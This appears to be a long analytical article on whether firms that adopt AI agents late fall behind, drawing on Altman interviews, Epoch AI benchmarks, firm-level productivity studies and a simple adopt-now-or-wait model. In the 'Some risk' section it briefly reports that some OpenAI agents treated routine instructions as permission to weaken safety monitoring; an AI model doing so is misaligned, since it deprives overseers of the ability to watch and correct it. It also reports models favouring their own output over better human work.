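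Old processes can cancel out most of the gain from using agents. If an invoice spends six days waiting for three signatures, an agent that saves ten minutes of checking hardly speeds up the payment. Aaron Levie, who runs the online storage company Box, said at the same summit that firms must adapt their workflows to agents rather than the reverse, according to Cisco. OpenAI markets Frontier as working with the systems a firm already has. Both can be right, because a firm can keep its accounting software and still drop two of the signatures. But a vendor can't make that second change for the firm, and the managers who would no longer sign may object.

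Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August that, out of habit, he still pasted text between messaging apps and scrolled through his inbox looking for the least painful email to open, although Codex could do much of this for him. He said part of him still felt that "doing this kind of stuff is what it means to work". If the head of OpenAI still works this way, a training video is unlikely to change the habits of a clerk who has processed invoices by hand for 20 years.

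### "Some risk"

At Cisco's summit, Altman also warned that adopting AI workers would take "some risk". OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. A firm therefore has to keep its log of an agent's actions where the agent can't alter it, and somebody has to read that log. Small firms will find this hard because the person who sets up the agent is often the only one who could check on it.

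A more ordinary risk is that the work isn't good enough. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

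This undermines one of OpenAI's selling points. When it launched Frontier, the company wrote that what slows its customers down "isn't model intelligence" but how they build and run agents, and Cisco's recap of Altman's talk includes the same claim. That may be true for checking invoices, but the models are still part of the problem for work like Epoch's, even though they have improved a great deal since February.

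The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. A firm choosing an AI worker should therefore test the candidates on its own tasks. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason to have the clerk review the agent's work, rather than save money by having the agent review it.

Research is harder than most office work, and firms employ many people who wouldn't meet Epoch's standard either. An agent that reaches 82 per cent of that standard for a small fraction of a salary may be worth having if somebody can fix the rest. It isn't worth having when checking its work costs nearly as much as doing it, as the wholesaler's figures show.

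### Altman's August admission

Senra released the interview on 23 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026). He asked Altman about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which provides software for online shops. Metacast's *Tobi Lütke, Shopify* (2026) shows that Lütke had been on the podcast in January. Lütke had said that 2026 would be the year when every business was up for grabs. He said somebody was going to build a version of Shopify designed around AI, and he wanted to be the one to do it. At night he was rebuilding Shopify's product from scratch.

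Altman admired Lütke and thought he was usually six to eight months ahead of other chief executives, according to the long Chinese version of the interview in Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026). But Altman wasn't sure that 2026 would be that year, and said, "I might disagree with him a little bit there." He thought that many software businesses were open to challenge from competitors, but not every business was. Some that had nothing to do with AI might even do better for that reason, because people would want experiences without technology.

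When Senra asked why software was vulnerable, Altman said that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected much more disruption "very quickly", with software businesses at risk right away. He said he had been wrong about the speed because "the economy just has so much inertia", with people continuing to buy from the same company and use their tools in the same way. He was grateful that this would make the transition smoother, but concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

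The published transcriptions differ slightly but agree on the sentence about inertia. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes the part about GPT-4 most fully in English, but its headline is too broad, since Altman was talking about how soon disruption would come. The article also jokes that he blamed people for not adopting his products, which he partly did, though he blamed his industry too. The Next Web quotes him as saying that AI had not had its "iPhone moment" and that "this is mostly a product failure". TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) attributes to Senra the story about people who kept going to Blockbuster video shops after Netflix began posting DVDs, while the other two accounts that include the story attribute it to Altman.

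Altman was admitting a mistake from 2023, not taking back any of his February predictions. He had already admitted much of it in February, when he called his earlier expectations of adoption "naive". At an event in New Delhi that month, he said that change would be slower than people in the industry predicted because society had more inertia, according to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026). He was still enthusiastic about AI workers in September, when he told Axios that anyone who wanted a company now had "genius-level employees in every area of expertise".

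But timing matters more to his prediction about AI workers than he acknowledged. At the same event in New Delhi, he described a company that planned to spend 2026 on strategy and 2027 on preparation before deploying AI in 2028, and called this "a catastrophic mistake". Whether it is depends on the company's competitors and customers. If the same inertia holds back all its competitors, a company that deploys AI in 2028 may be about average. If customers keep buying from the same company out of habit, a slow firm has longer to catch up before it loses them.

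## Do firms that adopt AI workers late fall behind?

Firms that adopt AI late have fallen behind a little so far, and nobody has shown that they can't catch up. In the broadest studies, adopters' sales or output per worker rose by about 4 per cent, and very small online shops gained far more. Most executives still see no effect on productivity. AI workers may widen the gap, but most of the data predate easy access to them.

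Late adopters would face the "huge disadvantage" Altman describes only if early adopters gain from AI workers, the gain lasts, and latecomers can't copy it cheaply. If an invoice agent saves a wholesaler $2,400 a month, and a competitor installs the same agent two years later for a small fee, the competitor has missed $57,600 in savings, but the gap then stops growing.

### How adopters have done

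Four large recent studies compare firms that have adopted AI with other firms. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) covers Europe. *Scaling up* (JPMorganChase Institute) uses bank records of small businesses, and Lichtenberg (2026) gives its main figures in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers shops on a Chinese e-commerce platform. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish payroll records.

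| Study | Adopters | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI adoption, productivity and employment* | EU firms, in a sample of over 12,000 EU and US firms | EU firms whose US counterparts used less AI | Output per worker 4% higher |
| JPMorganChase Institute | Small businesses that paid for AI month after month, in a sample of about 124,000 | Businesses that only tried it | Revenue about 4% higher in the first year |
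| Barwick and colleagues | Online shops with yearly sales below about $700,000 | Similar shops without the AI tools | Monthly sales 51.6% higher |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 | Each firm's own earlier trend, and firms without AI | Employment 11% below trend by late 2025 |

The Chinese result is large partly because the shops are small. A shop with 20 orders a month needs only ten more to grow by 50 per cent, and the smallest shops gained the most in proportion to their size. The platform also did most of the work of adopting AI, by building it into the software that shops already used to write listings, edit product pictures and answer customers.

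The Danish result is harder to interpret, because a firm with fewer employees may be doing the same work with less labour or may be growing more slowly. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Employment fell 25 per cent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 per cent below in the others. This suggests that AI was doing some of the work, but about half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable.

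### Better-run firms adopt first

Adopters may do better because they were better firms to begin with, which economists call selection. Suppose 100 well-run firms grow by 6 per cent a year, 100 others grow by 2 per cent, and AI has no effect on any of them. If 60 of the well-run firms and 20 of the others adopt AI, adopters will grow by 5 per cent on average and non-adopters by 3.3 per cent, and a simple comparison of the two groups would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

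Well-managed and productive firms are more likely to adopt AI. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, found that good management in UK firms was more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms that were good at setting targets were especially likely to use AI. In France, Calvino and Fontanelli found that AI users were more productive mostly because productive firms had chosen to use it, according to the literature review in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). The exception was firms that developed their own AI.

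The four studies deal with selection in different ways. The European study gives each EU firm the adoption rate of similar US firms, regardless of its own AI use. A badly run Belgian manufacturer gets the same figure as a well-run one, so differences in management can't produce the result. The method could still mislead if something else, such as rising demand for an industry's products, raised both AI use in the US and productivity in Europe.

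The JPMorganChase Institute compares regular users with businesses that also tried AI. This is better than comparing them with all businesses, but those that kept paying probably found AI more useful, and those that gave up might not have gained 4 per cent by continuing. Regular users also began to put a larger share of their card spending into digital marketing, so advertising may have brought in some of the extra revenue.

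Barwick and colleagues matched each adopter with similar shops and compared how their sales changed. An owner might start using AI when the shop was already about to expand, which would make AI's effect look larger than it was. The researchers checked for this with a second method, based on outside influences on adoption, and it supported the result. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the fall in employment, because a firm may decide to use AI and hire fewer people as part of the same plan.

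*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no consistent link between deeper AI use and revenue per employee at large US companies from 2016 to 2025. One possible reason is that companies with less productive employees were keener to try AI, which could hide a gain from using it. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that AI use and labour productivity were positively associated across European countries, but a country-level association is little evidence of which firms pulled ahead.

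### From a faster task to a larger profit

In experiments and staged roll-outs inside firms, AI has made customer-service staff and programmers faster. The firm as a whole may gain much less, as Chen and Stratton found when extra code piled up waiting for review. People may also use AI badly. Barwick and colleagues cite research by Otis and others in which an AI business assistant helped high-performing entrepreneurs and hurt low-performing ones. Both groups got similar advice but chose to act on different parts of it.

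Higher sales may add little profit. The small businesses in the JPMorganChase data took in about $47,000 more in their first year of regular AI use, but Lichtenberg reports that their expenses rose by about $31,000. The difference is about $16,000, though both figures are estimates. The Institute concluded that margins "remain largely unchanged". Most of the European gain came from more equipment and software per worker, which firms had to pay for, and adopters also paid higher wages.

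Altman could be right even if margins haven't changed. Two wholesalers might sell the same goods for $100 and pay $95 to supply them. One uses AI to cut its costs to $93 and lowers its price to $98. It still makes $5 per sale, so AI seems to have done nothing for its profits. The other has to match the new price and now makes only $3, 40 per cent less. A competitor's small saving can therefore badly hurt a late adopter, but only until the late adopter makes the same saving.

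Researchers would have to follow the firms that didn't adopt AI to see whether they fell behind. The Chinese study comes closest. In the product categories where customers had had the most trouble finding what they wanted, existing shops sold more, new shops opened and more new products appeared. Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expanded the market rather than just moving sales from non-adopters to adopters.

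### The productivity delay

Executives report smaller effects than most of these comparisons suggest. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89 per cent said AI had not changed productivity at their firms over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said the same of employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent.

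Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 US finance executives about productivity in two ways. When asked directly, the executives said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025. The researchers also asked how AI had changed each firm's revenue and employment, and calculated

implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

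with both changes in per cent. The average was only 0.6 per cent, and at least three quarters of the firms had no implied gain at all. Many had barely started. The median firm had 118 employees, and median spending on AI that year was $2,000.

The researchers think the two averages differ mainly because revenue takes time to arrive. The executives' forecasts for 2026 imply a gain of 1.8 per cent, the same as the gain they thought they had already made in 2025. This is consistent with a delay of about a year, and the finance chiefs in the survey have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales. But executives who overrate AI and expect the gain to show up in next year's accounts could have given the same answers.

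Productivity can even fall before it rises, a pattern that economists call a J-curve. If a firm of 100 people takes five off their usual jobs for a year to rewrite procedures and train the others, it may lose about 5 per cent of its output before it gains anything. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of AI research, includes a study of industrial AI in the US in which older establishments lost productivity at first and gained later.

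The usual historical comparison is with electricity, and the economic historian Paul David set it out in a 1990 paper. As Lichtenberg retells it, many American factory owners around 1900 replaced their steam engine with an electric dynamo and changed nothing else. Belts still drove every machine at the same speed from one central source, in a building several storeys high. Productivity hardly changed. It rose in factories that spread out over one floor, put a small motor on each machine and arranged the machines in the order of the work. US manufacturing productivity didn't start growing quickly until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

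This history partly supports Altman, because factories that reorganised did pull ahead. But an owner who bought a dynamo in 1900 and kept the old layout got little from being early. Something similar may be happening to small businesses now. In the JPMorganChase data, firms at least eight years old had no detectable revenue gain at any point in 18 months. Firms aged four to seven were 7.3 per cent ahead of the comparison group in the last six of those months. Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report, told Lichtenberg that older firms' established processes might be the reason, but that the data couldn't be used to test this.

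The comparison with electricity is weak in that it can be used to excuse any disappointing result. If AI has not raised productivity, its supporters can reply that electricity took 40 years to do so. Finance executives' forecast of a one-year delay is more useful because it can be checked against their firms' 2026 accounts.

### The case for adopting early

The best reason to start early is to build up knowledge and working practices that a firm can't buy later. Over two years, the wholesaler's clerks would learn which invoices the agent gets wrong and which payment limits are too strict, and managers would have time to drop signature requirements that delay payments. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which reviews earlier research, reports that returns from AI tend to turn from negative to positive as firms invest in data, training and new ways of working. It also cites work by Babina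 and colleagues, who found that firms that actively adopted AI had faster sales growth and higher market values.

The French exception is consistent with this. If only firms that develop their own AI show a clear gain after researchers account for selection, the advantage may lie in what competitors can't buy from a vendor.

Accumulated data gives early adopters only a limited advantage. A late adopter also has years of old invoices, which it can give to an agent on the first day. It lacks a record of the agent's mistakes and the clerks' corrections, which is useful but takes only months to build up.

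An early adopter can also cut its prices, as in the example of the two wholesalers. If customers switch for the lower price and stay with the early adopter out of habit, the late adopter's loss will outlast the difference in costs. The inertia that Altman blamed for slow disruption would then hurt the late adopter.

### The case for waiting

In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, 42 per cent of the firms that had not invested in AI said the technology was too immature. The survey ended in January 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Frontier. After that release, a firm that had spent 2025 building its own system for managing agents could have rented one instead. Connections have also become easier, since a Salesforce customer can now use the ready-made ChatGPT plugin instead of building one.

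The Chinese platform charges shops RMB 99 (about $14) a month for its AI tools, after a free month. At that price, a shop saves almost nothing by waiting and should probably start now. But the low price also makes it easier for a shop that starts late to catch up, since it can get the same tools in minutes for the same $14.

Latecomers can also learn from other firms' mistakes. Fortune (2026) describes a randomised experiment, published by *Harvard Business Review* in May, in which treating AI like a person made people feel less accountable and review its work less well. In a separate experiment by the Boston Consulting Group, employees blamed their AI colleagues for problems and became more careless with their own work. A firm that starts now can avoid some of this by not calling its agents "co-workers".

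Some early adopters have also spent too much. J.P. Morgan Private Bank reports that some large technology companies have cut back on outside AI tools because of the cost, and that one scrapped an internal leaderboard meant to encourage employees to use AI. A study listed in *From the firm- to the application-level* found that French firms that used AI in 2019 had more volatile productivity growth, mainly if they had bought the AI from someone else. That was an older kind of AI, used for prediction. Still, a small firm may care more about a bad year than about the average.

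### When waiting pays

A firm can compare the five-year returns from adopting AI now and adopting it in two years. Adopting now costs $100,000, while adopting in two years costs $40,000 because the tools will be cheaper and easier to install. Once the AI is installed, the firm gains g dollars a year.

Adopting now: 5g − 10

Adopting in two years: 3g − 4

A firm that waits two years gives up 2g and saves 6, so it comes out ahead if g is below 3. This leaves out any customers it permanently loses during the wait. If their absence costs the firm 1 a year in years three to five, waiting costs another 3.

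| Yearly gain (g) | Adopt now | Adopt in two years | Adopt in two years, with customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | –5 | –1 | –4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

With a gain of 2.5 from AI, waiting is slightly better if the customers stay and clearly worse if they leave. Losing them lowers the gain below which waiting is better from 3 to 1.5. If that loss costs the firm 2 a year, waiting is never better, however small the gain from AI.

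Improvements in AI tools have the opposite effect. If the AI on sale in two years brings in 1 more per year than today's, and the early adopter can't upgrade, waiting is more profitable whenever g is below 4.5. This matters mainly to firms that build their own systems and would have to rebuild them to upgrade, because firms that rent their AI usually get new models as they come out.

The size of the gain and whether lost customers return therefore matter more than the date of adoption. The studies give rough estimates of the gain, but they don't report whether customers who left a late adopter came back. Loyalty also varies a lot between industries. A wholesaler's customers may compare prices every month, so a late adopter could win them back by matching the lower price, but a payroll company's customers may not consider switching again for years.

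Altman's warning was about firms that aren't set up to adopt quickly, so it doesn't rule out waiting deliberately. A firm could put its records in order, decide who may see them, and wait for prices to fall before buying an agent. It could then move fast despite adopting late. The preparation would be useful even if the first agents were disappointing.

### What national productivity can't settle

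US output per hour outside farming rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is close to the 2.2 per cent a year the bureau calculated in March for the current business cycle, so it shows no obvious surge from AI. But the comparison starts from a high point, because productivity had risen at an annual rate of 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

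Productivity growth figures also vary from quarter to quarter and get revised. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth of 3.6 per cent at an annual rate, but only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing. The first-quarter estimate was revised from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent, according to Quartz (2026). In the UK, output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter, but McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles explain in *Q3 2026* that an older method counts more hours of work and so shows slower growth.

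Any effect of AI would be hard to detect among these movements. Last winter, businesses that used AI accounted for about 32 per cent of US employment. If each had raised its output per worker by 4 per cent, as in the European study, national productivity would be about 1.3 per cent higher, or roughly 0.4 points a year over three years. In March, revised figures and one extra quarter of data raised the estimate of average annual productivity growth over the business cycle by 0.2 points, half the size of that effect.

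Better national productivity data still wouldn't settle Altman's claim, because they give an average across firms and his claim is about the gap between them. Growth of 2.1 per cent could mean that output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent at every firm and none fell behind. It could also mean that output per hour rose by 6.2 per cent at early adopters employing half the country's workers and fell by 2 per cent at all the other firms.
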